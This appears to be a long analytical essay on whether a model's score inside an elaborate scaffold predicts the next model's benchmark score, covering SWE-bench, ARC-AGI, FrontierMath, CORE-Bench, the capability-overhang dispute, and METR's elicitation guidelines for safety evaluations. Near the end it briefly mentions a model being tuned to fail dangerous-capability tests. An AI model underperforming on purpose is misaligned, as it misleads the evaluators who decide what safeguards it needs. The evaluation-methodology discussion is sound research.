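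This looks like a modest success for the level reading. However, the scaffold's gain was always between 4.8 and 7.5 points, so the scaffolded score was the current score plus about six. Adding six points each time would have given forecasts that missed by 2.7 points on average. The scaffolded scores do no better than that if the 11 excluded tasks count as failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its scaffold too. Six was chosen in hindsight, but the comparison suggests that the variation in the scaffold's gain was little help in predicting the next model's score. Sonnet 4 had the biggest gain, but the improvement that followed it was smaller than the one that followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

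The forecast's accuracy also depends on which model is treated as the successor. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and it scored 74.5%. Sonnet 4's scaffolded score of 80.2% would have been nearly 6 points too high as a forecast, and the trend would have been about 7 points too high. A forecast of no change from Sonnet 4's unscaffolded score would have been closer than either.

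The trend line reached the scaffolded score about two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two months after Sonnet 4 and four and a half months after Sonnet 4.5. Later models actually matched those scores after three months, six months and about six months. Gaps between releases explain some of the delay, but the wait after Sonnet 4 was three times as long as the trend implied, and it could not have been predicted from the scaffolded score.

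The lead-time formula can also be used to estimate the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain from the waits. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a wait of 87 days corresponds to a gain of about 2, and a wait of six months to about 4. Those values are well below the 10 or more that Davidson and colleagues found for tree search on short programming problems. They are plausible for a scaffold that only retries and selects, although a wait that depends on four tasks can't determine them precisely.

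### Which simple loop, and which tests

Anthropic ran its own scaffold on its own machines. Outside tests of the same models gave lower scores, which changes the lead times. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* cites an independent score of 69.8% for Sonnet 4.5 from the testing company Vals AI, against Anthropic's 77.2%. By that measure, Sonnet 4.5 had not yet matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scaffolded score from seven months earlier. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which is above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scaffolded score but below Sonnet 4's, so it no longer matches Sonnet 4's scaffolded score from six months earlier.

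Anthropic's simple set-up for Sonnet 4.5 included an instruction to use tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write tests before attempting the repair. Such advice counts as scaffolding here, so 77.2% is slightly too high as a minimal-scaffold score, and the real gain from scaffolding may have exceeded 4.8 points.

Anthropic's selection method may not have been the strongest available. Anthropic wrote that open-source developers and startups had greatly improved results with the same model by optimising their scaffolds. Later models would have taken longer to match a higher scaffolded score from one of these groups. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though, richer tools alone seem to have added nothing. Trae, which makes a coding product, measured 60.6% to 62.6% for a single attempt in its own scaffold, about the same as in Anthropic's simple one. Trae then turned to choosing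 among several patches.

Retrying can plausibly account for gains of this size. In its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the coding company Verdent says its agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% when a success on any of three attempts counted. The second figure assumes a selector that always picks a successful attempt if there is one. Anthropic's scaffolded scores mostly measured how often a model could solve a task in at least one of several tries, and reinforcement learning is good at making such occasional successes reliable. That would explain why the next model's score tended to be close to the scaffolded score, but the scores alone can't establish that training on those successes caused the improvement.

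The benchmark itself is a further problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that developers have run different subsets, with 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Epoch AI uses 484. These differences are small, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes larger faults. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it stopped recommending the benchmark.

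The audit casts doubt on the highest scores. It implies that about 82 tasks are faulty, so a model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview's 93.9% means it passed at least 50 of the faulty tasks. A very capable model might guess what an unreasonable test requires, but a model that had seen the published fix would do so more easily. Such exposure makes later models look better in a minimal scaffold and lead times look shorter. It could easily have determined whether Opus 4.5 scored just above or just below 80.2%.

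Scores also rose quickly on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months. At that rate of about 7 points a month, a scaffold that added 5 to 7 points would have matched only three or four weeks of progress. The rise was uneven. Opus 4.5 scored 52.0%, Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%, and Mythos Preview then reached 77.8%. A scaffold on Opus 4.6 would have had to add 24 points to forecast Mythos Preview's score accurately. OpenAI later audited this benchmark for faults too.

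### Search tests with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, the technical document published with the model, contains two comparisons that avoid several of these problems. On BrowseComp-Plus, Anthropic ran both models with the same search tool and the same grader. One set-up only cleared old search results from the context, while the other also gave the model a memory so it could save notes and continue in a fresh context.

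Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.4% without the memory and 67.2% with it. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% without it, which is the closest match in the table and fits the level reading almost exactly. But each figure comes from a single run, and the simpler set-up was not quite minimal because it still cleared results automatically. The memory still raised Opus 4.5's score, to 72.9%.

In the second comparison, on an internal test of hard searches, a lead model divided the work among subagents that searched in parallel. Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.5% when leading Sonnet 4.5 subagents. Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% alone and 92.3% when leading Opus subagents. A forecast based on the level reading would have been about 8 points too low for Opus 4.5 alone. The setup may also have suited Sonnet 4.5 badly, because the lead model could not search for itself and had to be good at delegating. When Opus 4.5 led the same Sonnet subagents,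 the score rose to 85.4%.

The scores for Sonnet 4.5 and its successor show that one model's scaffolded score can be similar to the next model's score with a simpler setup. But Anthropic published both models' scores together, so nobody outside the company could have used Sonnet 4.5's scaffolded scores as a forecast.

### Reasoning modes on ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the model must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. On 3 February 2026, a system that Johan Land built on top of existing models scored 72.9%. In Anthropic's comparison from November 2025, the best single model was Opus 4.5 with 37.6%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 31.1% and GPT-5.1 with 17.6%. The 35-point difference overstates what the system added, because stronger models had come out in the meantime.

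Days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. Whether this was a match depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Deep Think is a mode in which Google spends far more computation on each question than in ordinary use. It looks like a model with a minimal scaffold if the comparison is based on the user's effort, because the user needs no outside software. At an equal inference budget, it looks more like another scaffold, run by Google behind its own interface. Under the convention used so far, Deep Think is not part of the model, because users must choose it specially.

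Counting this case would not help the forecast much. Google can't have trained a model in response to a result that was a few days old, so the two efforts must have run in parallel. A few days' warning is also of little use, and the predicted score would have been wrong by almost 12 points. At most, the case shows how quickly a provider can match an outside system by spending more on inference.

### New problems on FrontierMath Tier 4

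Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of agents for mathematical research, solved 48% of FrontierMath Tier 4 in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems in June to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

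The corrections are unlikely to explain why a later single model matched the scaffolded system. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were also faulty, and the co-mathematician failed all of them for that reason, it would have solved 83% of the sound problems, still well below Astra's score. The lead time was therefore at most four months, and probably shorter, since a model released during the summer could have passed 48% before Astra did.

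The scaffolded score of 48% was a correct floor for later results, but it did not indicate how far they would rise. A forecaster who expected a model to score near 48% by September would have underestimated the result by half the test's problems. This case also doesn't show how much of the 48% came from the scaffold, which would require the score of the co-mathematician's underlying model on the same problems.

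### A counter-case on CORE-Bench Hard

CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, seems at first to contradict the claim. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists Sonnet 4 at 46.7% in that scaffold. Its page for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* lists the next Sonnet lower, at 37.8% in CORE-Agent (the benchmark's own scaffold) and 33.3% in the leaderboard's general scaffold. With more reasoning, the newer model came closer, and *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* lists it at 44.4% in CORE-Agent.

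Those percentages come from only 45 tasks. Sonnet 4 solved 21 of them in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 17 in CORE-Agent, or 20 with more reasoning. If the runs were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference of four tasks.

Grading errors were larger than that. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* page, Opus 4.5 did drastically better with the Claude Code scaffold, submitted by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, than with CORE-Agent, especially after manual scoring corrected some mistakes. The automatic score was 77.8% and the manual score was 95.5%, a difference of eight tasks. The leaderboard gives a manual score only for Opus 4.5, so the two Sonnet scores may also be too low, and by different amounts.

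The order of events further weakens the counter-case. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the leaderboard's developers say that Carlini contacted them after they had published their first results for Opus 4.5. The Claude Code runs with older models therefore appear to date from late 2025 at the earliest, when Sonnet 4.5 was already on sale. Sonnet 4's 46.7% is a measure of what the model could have done in May, but it wasn't available as a forecast before the model's successor was released.

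Another later model, Opus 4.1 from August 2025, did overtake Sonnet 4's scaffolded score within three months when run in CORE-Agent, where the leaderboard lists it at 51.1%. In Claude Code, however, Opus 4.1 scored only 42.2%, below the older and cheaper Sonnet 4. A forecaster's conclusion about whether Opus 4.1 had overtaken Sonnet 4 would therefore depend on which scaffold they looked at.

One problem is that neither of the leaderboard's other scaffolds is clearly minimal. Claude Code is basically a simple loop with a shell, and CORE-Agent may have held the newer models back. Within Claude Code, scores rose from 46.7% for Sonnet 4 to 62.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 77.8% for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's failure to match its predecessor's score is better evidence that an old scaffold can keep a new model from showing its ability than that the model lacked the ability. The leaderboard's developers have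 since declared the benchmark solved and stopped adding models, so newer releases won't settle the question there.

### An open case on ARC-AGI-3

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation published on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The level reading predicts that the next comparable model, whose result is not yet known, will score close to 100% on the Standard harness.

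The trend predicts much the same. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and a straight line from there through Astra's Standard score reaches 99.9% around 20 October 2026. Two models from different companies make a crude trend, and scores rarely follow a straight line to the top of a scale. But a score of 95% from the next strong model would fit either forecast. A score that stalls near 70% would be more informative, because it would count against both.

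Relabelling could also settle the case. If OpenAI built its context-management features into the model's normal interface, Astra's own minimal-scaffold score would become 99.9%. ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like comparison, so a fair test needs a later model run on the Standard harness.

### How many cases support the claim

If a miss of up to 3 points counts as a success, four of the nine cases support the level reading: the three SWE-bench pairs and BrowseComp-Plus. The forecasts for Anthropic's internal search test and ARC-AGI-2 miss by more. The FrontierMath comparison skips any models released in between, and whether the CORE-Bench Hard forecast succeeds depends on how much reasoning Sonnet 4.5 is allowed. Only the SWE-bench forecasts for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 beat the trend, and the Opus 4.5 forecast does so by less than a point.

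Fewer cases can test the timing reading, because a scaffolded score provides warning only if it comes before the later model's score. The SWE-bench pairs and FrontierMath meet that condition, and ARC-AGI-2 is a doubtful fifth case. Each time, a later model matched the scaffolded score within about half a year. This is less impressive than it sounds, because on any benchmark where models keep improving, some later model will eventually match any score below the ceiling. The waits would support the timing reading if the size of the scaffold's gain had predicted their length better than the trend did, but three waits, one of them decided by four tasks, are too few to show that.

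Selection weakens the count further. The SWE-bench pairs share a benchmark, a company and a method, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Anthropic supplied all four successes on the level reading, and it chose which scores to publish, with no obligation to report a scaffold that added nothing. The remaining cases are in the table because they set a record or because a leaderboard drew attention to a large gap, and scaffolds with ordinary results rarely get noticed in either way. Benchmarks also drop out of use once models do well on them, which leaves unmatched scores without a later test.

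A fairer sample would include every model on a leaderboard, each run in the same minimal and elaborate scaffolds on its release date, before anyone knew how the next model would do. Until someone collects such a sample, the evidence for the level reading is one well-documented series of Claude models on a flawed benchmark and one close match on a search test. None of this evidence bears on the task reading, because total scores do not show whether the tasks a later model newly solved were the ones its predecessor had solved only inside the scaffold.

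## Forecasts from scaffolded scores and their sources of error

The comparisons so far all used models that had already been released. A forecast made in advance is a harder test because nobody can choose the case after seeing the result. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published such a forecast in February 2025 for January 2026. They drew one curve for models in a simple scaffold and another for models in the best public scaffolds, so the outcome also helps show whether scaffolded scores gave forecasters any extra information.

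### From release date to benchmark score

The forecast begins by converting a release date into a rating of general ability. Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. They took the frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten, and fitted a straight line:

Elo = a × (release date) + b.

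They then converted the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, fitted to all the models they had:

score = σ(c × Elo + d), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

The constants a, b, c and d are estimated from the data. The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1 and rises fastest when the score is near one half. As an invented example, suppose u is −0.7 at an Elo rating of 1,300 and grows by 0.9 with every 100 points. Ratings of 1,300, 1,400, 1,500 and 1,600 then give scores of 33%, 55%, 75% and 88%. If ratings rise by 100 points a year, the benchmark score gains 22 points in the first year but only 13 in the third.

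Pimpale and colleagues chose this method by comparing six methods on 38 models with known scores on six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the scores of the second. Then they fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives each method's root mean square error for frontier models, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight. PC-1 is a single number that summarises a model's scores across many benchmarks.

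| Step in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 worked best in the backtest, but many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used the second-best method, which used Elo instead and typically missed by 9.5 points. The backtest was easier than the forecast that followed, because none of its benchmarks involved agents and some of its test periods lasted only two months.

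The lower curve used results from 17 models run in a scaffold with a shell, Python and a file editor. Each run stopped at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold was slightly more than minimal because it also included instructions to find the faulty file, fix the bug, write a test and run it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in this scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it. The upper curve combined such leaderboard results with those from the simple scaffold.

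The lower curve reached 54% in January 2026 and the upper one reached 87%. (The paper's list of contributions gives 55% and 85%.) Pimpale and colleagues expected the best scaffolds to pass 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected simple scaffolds to pass it in January 2028.

### The outcome in January 2026

By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 80.9% in Anthropic's simple scaffold. Both scores were below the 82.0% that Sonnet 4.5 reached with extra scaffolding, the highest such score among the Claude results above.

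| | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54 | 76.8 to 80.9 | 23 to 27 points too low |
| Best scaffold | 87 | 82.0 | 5 points too high |
| Gap between them | 33 | 1 to 5 | 28 to 32 points too wide |

Another team's system may have scored above 82.0% by then. Even if one had reached exactly 87%, the gap would have been at most about 10 points, less than a third of the forecast.

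The upper curve was the better forecast even for simple scaffolds, missing their scores by 6 to 10 points. It also predicted timing better. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in a simple scaffold in spring 2026, close to the upper curve's date for 90% and long before the lower curve's, although the benchmark's faulty tests and leaked solutions make scores that high suspect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2% in its best public scaffold in 2024, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did about as well in Anthropic's simple scaffold in February 2025, solving 62.3% of all 500 tasks.

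Much of the gap in early 2025 came from a weak baseline, so this is weaker evidence for the level reading than it looks. Anthropic had already reported 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only a shell and a text editor, while Pimpale and colleagues got 33% with a similar scaffold. Unless the two tests used different versions of the model, more than half of the 29-point gap arose because the simple scaffold didn't make full use of its tools. The limit of 50 messages may have contributed.

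Better measurements of performance with simple scaffolds would have given nearly the same forecast as the upper curve. An S-shaped curve through Anthropic's two simple-scaffold scores, 49% in October 2024 and 62.3% in February 2025, reaches about 86% in January 2026. Two points are a weak basis for any curve, and the second score only became available at the end of February. But because the two forecasts are so close, the upper curve's success doesn't establish that scores from elaborate scaffolds contained information that simple-scaffold scores lacked.

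### Testing whether a scaffolded score adds anything

The leading-indicator test described at the start compares forecasts from the trend alone with forecasts that also use the predecessor's scaffolded score. It requires a series of model releases, with each model run in both the same minimal scaffold and the strongest scaffold available at the time.

The forecaster must fit both methods to earlier releases and judge them on later ones, because adding an input can never worsen a method's fit to the earlier releases. Even a column of random numbers would appear to help on those.

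In this invented dataset, the scaffold's gain is the difference between a model's two scores.

| Model | Minimal-scaffold score | Scaffold's gain | Rise to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 52 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 57 | 13 | 11 |

The average rise over the first four rows is 8 points, so the trend forecast adds 8 to the current score. It predicts 60 for model 6 and 65 for model 7. The actual scores are 57 and 68, so it misses by 3 points each time.

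The best straight line through the same four rows is

rise = 1.6 + 0.8 × gain.

This predicts 56 for model 6 and 69 for model 7, each off by 1 point. The scaffolded score passes the test because the scaffold added the most points just before the largest improvements.

Suppose the scaffold had instead added 13 points to model 5 and 3 points to model 6. The average gain would be the same, but the line would predict 64 and 61, missing by 7 points each time, and forecasts that ignored the scaffold would be more accurate.

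Pimpale and colleagues' backtest compared six methods based on release dates, compute and general measures of ability. None used an earlier model's scaffolded score, so the backtest didn't test whether that score predicts the next model's capability. A proper test would also need far more releases than the invented example. If the true correlation between the gain and the part of the rise not explained by the trend were 0.5, a study would need about 29 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies have released that many comparable models, so the study would have to combine data from several companies and benchmarks.

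### One trend behind both scores

The gain from a scaffold and the improvement from the next model can both depend on how far the current score is below the benchmark's maximum. This can easily mislead a forecaster, as the Claude scores on SWE-bench Verified show.

| Model | Minimal-scaffold score | Scaffold's gain | Rise to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
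| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

The gain in the first row is from Anthropic's 49% to the best public scaffold's 62.2%, while the other gains come from Anthropic's own parallel attempts. The correlation between the last two columns is 0.79, which looks strong if those columns are viewed alone.

But the minimal-scaffold score alone predicts the rises better than the gain does. A straight line based on that score misses the four rises by 0.7 points on average, compared with 2.0 for a line based on the gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 51 points short of a perfect score, so a scaffold or a successor had more room to improve on it than on Sonnet 4.5, which was only 23 points short. Accounting for this difference leaves almost no variation in the rises for the gain to explain. Four rises are too few to show whether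 the gain would improve forecasts in a larger sample.

*AI4AI at Test-Time*, in which stronger models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, found the same dependence in a more controlled setting. Across its combinations of builder, benchmark and scaffolded model, the gain from scaffolding had a correlation of 0.75 with the room left above the plain score.

### Picking the best of many scaffolds

If twenty teams each try a different scaffold and a forecaster uses the highest score, the forecast will usually be too high. Suppose all twenty scaffolds are equally good and have a 50% chance of solving each task in a 100-task benchmark. Their scores will typically vary by about 5 points either way by luck, and the highest will average about 59%. The forecaster would then overestimate the winning scaffold by about 9 points. With 500 tasks, the overestimate falls to about 4 points.

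The number of attempts at a benchmark matters, as well as luck. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the two curves gave 55% and 66% for January 2026. They thought the gap was much narrower than on SWE-bench because far fewer people had worked on getting high Cybench scores. If so, a wide gap partly reflects how many people have worked on a benchmark, which has no obvious connection with the next model's ability.

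Testing the chosen scaffold on fresh tasks removes most of the luck from its score. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, builder models tuned their scaffolds on a sample of 195 questions, and the researchers then scored the finished scaffolds on the full set of 3,900. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sample score averaged only 0.021 higher than the full score.

A still more generous way to count is to credit every task that any scaffold solved. The best scaffolds in that study together corrected 97% of the questions that the plain model had got wrong, but many of the questions offered only two answers. Five random guesses at such a question would include the right answer 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Such totals are more useful for tasks that are almost impossible to guess correctly, such as mathematical problems with long numerical answers.

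### Tuning to one benchmark

The best scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified often contain knowledge of the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues mention separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying. Prompts like these might also help fix other bugs, but some tuning exploits features found only in the benchmark.

BigToM, one of the four benchmarks in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asks what a character in a short story believes or will do after something has changed. The answer depends largely on whether the character saw the change, and the wording often shows this. Many of the scaffolds therefore used ordinary code to find the relevant phrase and choose the answer. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.503 on BigToM with a plain prompt and 1.000 with the scaffolds that GPT-5.5 wrote.

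A stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rose from 0.761 with a plain prompt to an average of 0.871 in its scaffolds, but 96% of that gain came from BigToM. Its average score fell slightly on two of the other three benchmarks. Using the overall rise to forecast better social reasoning in the next Gemini model would therefore mean relying on a trick for one set of stories.

Developers can also tune the next model to a benchmark, sometimes without meaning to. METR (2026) points out that any task a program can grade can also serve as a training environment, and that developers train their models extensively on such tasks. This makes it hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate performance on real work. These tests also tend to use well-defined tasks that require little background knowledge, unlike many real jobs.

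A tuned scaffold can therefore forecast the next benchmark score correctly without predicting general ability, as with the date-format hint described earlier.

### Knowledge written into the scaffold

A scaffold can also contain knowledge that the model lacks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. Each builder received 5% of the questions with their answers and could write any prompts or code. GPT-5.4-mini's average score over the four benchmarks rose from 0.488 with a plain prompt to a mean of 0.763 over 57 scaffolded runs, and the best run reached 0.912.

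GPT-5.4, the larger model in the same family, scored 0.619 without a scaffold. That gives a sense of what a better model can do on its own, though GPT-5.4 isn't a successor to the mini version. The mean scaffolded score would have overestimated GPT-5.4's score by 14 points, and the best run would have overestimated it by 29.

The gains came largely from moving work from the model into code. Scaffolds that answered more of the questions by code alone tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. In one run, a scaffold written by Opus 4.7 answered essentially every question in code and scored 0.879. GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing to that result, so B(M, H) barely depended on M, and a much weaker model would have scored about the same. The score was evidence of Opus 4.7's programming skill and was no use for forecasting the performance of GPT-5.4-mini's successor.

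GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself, which raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 depending on the coding program it worked in. That is around 70% of the mean gain over all the builders, so much of the improvement didn't require a stronger model's knowledge. But it did require the example answers, which a model doesn't have when it first attempts a task. The self-built scaffolds used code to answer many questions, so they are better evidence that GPT-5.4-mini can write a program to solve a familiar type of puzzle than that it can reason about beliefs.

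Before using a scaffolded score as a forecast, evaluators can run the same scaffold with a much weaker model, or with random guesses in place of the model's answers. If the score barely falls, the ability is in the scaffold. A developer might still pass the knowledge on by training the next model on the scaffold's outputs, but that would depend on the developer's decision and not on anything the current model can do.

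### Training methods that no scaffold foreshadowed

Selection, tuning and imported knowledge tend to make forecasts too high, while new training methods can make them too low. New methods probably explain much of the lower curve's 23-to-27-point miss. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted almost all their predictions to models that improved mainly through larger-scale pretraining, and they warned that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 might bring faster progress than either curve predicted.

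Years before o1, engineers were prompting models to reason step by step and sampling many answers. These scaffolds gave some hint of what was coming, but they didn't show how much training would add. On Epoch AI's central estimate, reasoning training was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, and extra inference did not fully replace it. A forecaster who put GPT-4o in a scaffold that sampled many step-by-step answers would therefore have had the right general idea but forecast too low a score.

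The scaffolded score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was also far too low as a forecast, though public results don't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's jump came from new training methods.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The upper curve started from the most successful public scaffolds, which pushed it up, and left out reasoning training, which pushed it down. Its forecast for January 2026 came within 5 points of the best scaffolded score in the comparison, but a forecaster has no reason to expect the two errors to offset each other as closely next time.

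### The dispute over untapped ability

These forecasts rest on a disputed question about how much current models could already do if people used them better. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in March 2023 that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" and that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of its abilities at release (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Gabriel Alfour argues more broadly in *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad* that better prompts, fine-tuning, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), scaffolding and sampling would all get more out of existing models, and that most people underestimate how much. When a commenter asked for a concrete task that today's models could do with better elicitation, Alfour replied that people will know far more about using models in three years, just as they know more now than three years ago. Being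 unable to name such a task today is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

*Opinions on whether it's positive/negative to build tools like Cursor / Codebuff / Replit?* tentatively suggests that a "scaffolding overhang" may be most of what separates current systems from superintelligent autonomous agents. Its author avoids working on coding tools for this reason.

The opposing view is that companies already train most of the easily reached ability into their models, so further work on a scaffold gains little compared with waiting some months for better post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training). Its supporters can cite METR's 2024 experiment, in which OpenAI's further training raised GPT-4's score by about three times as many points as METR's scaffold work did. However, that experiment left out some of the strongest designs. Agents such as Language Agent Tree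 Search are designed to submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow.

Alfour's most specific claim is that coding products such as Claude Code and Cursor do much better than the models alone, mainly because of their scaffolding. Controlled tests of Claude Code contradict this for unsupervised work. METR found that Claude Code had no advantage over a simple loop with Opus 4.5, and Liu and Han found an average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on the easier software repairs.

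Alfour's argument about the future is harder to test, but old models in newer scaffolds offer some evidence. If scaffolds could get old models to do most of what later models do, an old model in a recent scaffold should perform about as well as a new one. On CORE-Bench Hard, Sonnet 4 scored 46.7% in Claude Code in late 2025, and Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in the same scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, outside developers raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 49% to 62.2%, well short of the 80.9% that Opus 4.5 reached a year later in a simple loop. These comparisons may be unfair to the old models, since engineers lose interest in a model once a better one is available.

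The case against a large overhang relies heavily on results from software repair, where a shell already gives the model most of what it needs. But on the harder GAIA questions, the best scaffold raised Opus 4.7's score by 14 to 28 points, although unequal tools may explain some of that gain. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's context management added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. A company that waited for its next model to close a gap like that would miss a large improvement that was already available.

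More spending on each task may also reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, on the blog joelbkr, Joel Becker and a co-author at METR report that scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, kept rising as they allowed more attempts, though they had expected the scores to level off. Scores from a single long attempt usually leveled off, and the gains came from making many shorter attempts and keeping the best. A simple scaffold can do this because the agent can see its score on most of these tasks as it works.

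Becker and a co-author suspect that other benchmarks have the same problem. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to improve a small language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average. The benchmark's developers found that longer runs tended to score higher. In WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labor. Higher limits would probably raise these scores, but Becker and the co-author had not tested this and did not know which kinds of task stop benefiting from extra spending.

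Part of the disagreement comes from treating a model's untapped ability and the gain from a scaffold as the same quantity. Reasoning training brought a large improvement over GPT-4o. If reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes reliable, as Yue and colleagues argue, then GPT-4o already had much of that ability, but the scaffolds of the time couldn't reliably bring it out. Alfour would then be right that models have a lot of untapped ability, and the critics would be right that scaffold work is a poor way to reach it. A scaffolded score would tend to underestimate the next model whenever developers find a better way to train.

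## How evaluators allow for better scaffolds

Safety evaluators have to judge each model before its release, so they can't wait for the dispute over untapped ability to end. Underestimating the next model is also worse for them than overestimating it, because they may then approve a model that needed stronger safeguards.

METR gives three reasons for rating a model above its performance on the day of the test. Someone who steals the weights, downloads an open model or works for the developer can fine-tune the model and build a better scaffold. If the model is widely available, users will try many prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, and active elicitation makes this cheating harder.

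### From a tuned scaffold to a safety margin

METR's guidelines aim to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of elicitation, without making the evaluator do all of that work. The main steps are:

1. Give the model basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and put it in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason step by step, use a command line and manage tasks that outgrow its context.
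2. Run it on a development set of tasks, find the most important causes of failure and fix them. Repeat until no spurious failures remain. The evaluator must also have dealt with every other major type of failure, or with the five biggest causes if new types keep emerging.
3. Run the finished agent on a separate test set.
4. Read every test run that fell short of full marks and write down why. Correct the failures that the rules allow, and leave the rest.
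5. Report the score with any safety margin. Declare that the margin is believed to be sufficient and that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

The separate test set guards against tuning to particular tasks. If the agent does much better on the development set, METR treats the difference as a warning sign.

Step 4 depends on judging which failures someone could easily fix. To count as spurious, a failure in the model's behaviour should be one that an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct. It should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model keeps waiting for permission that nobody is there to give. Besides spurious and real failures, METR has a category called tradeoffs. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would let it complete that task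 but might make it fail others. Evaluators may fix tradeoffs at test time, or try to fix them on the development set and count any that remain as failures.

In a hypothetical example, a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that could score 70 on a 100-task hacking test. Its new model solves 34 tasks in a minimal scaffold and 46 after tuning on other tasks. An evaluator reads the 54 remaining failures and classes 8 as spurious, 10 as tradeoffs and 36 as real. She fixes the 8 spurious failures and reruns those tasks. The model solves 5 of them, which raises its score to 51. Adding a 12-point margin for better scaffolds gives 63, which is still below the threshold.

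Another evaluator could follow the same guidelines and get a different answer. METR also lets evaluators count spurious failures and tradeoffs as successes without rerunning them. Counting both this way would give 64 points before the margin and 76 after it, which is above the threshold.

METR restricts this freedom by having evaluators decide how to treat each known type of failure while they are still working on the development set. An outsider can then check the test records to see whether the evaluators followed their own decisions. The guidelines don't set the size of the margin, though. METR offered its GPT-4 experiments as research that could help set it, but GPT-4 is now obsolete.

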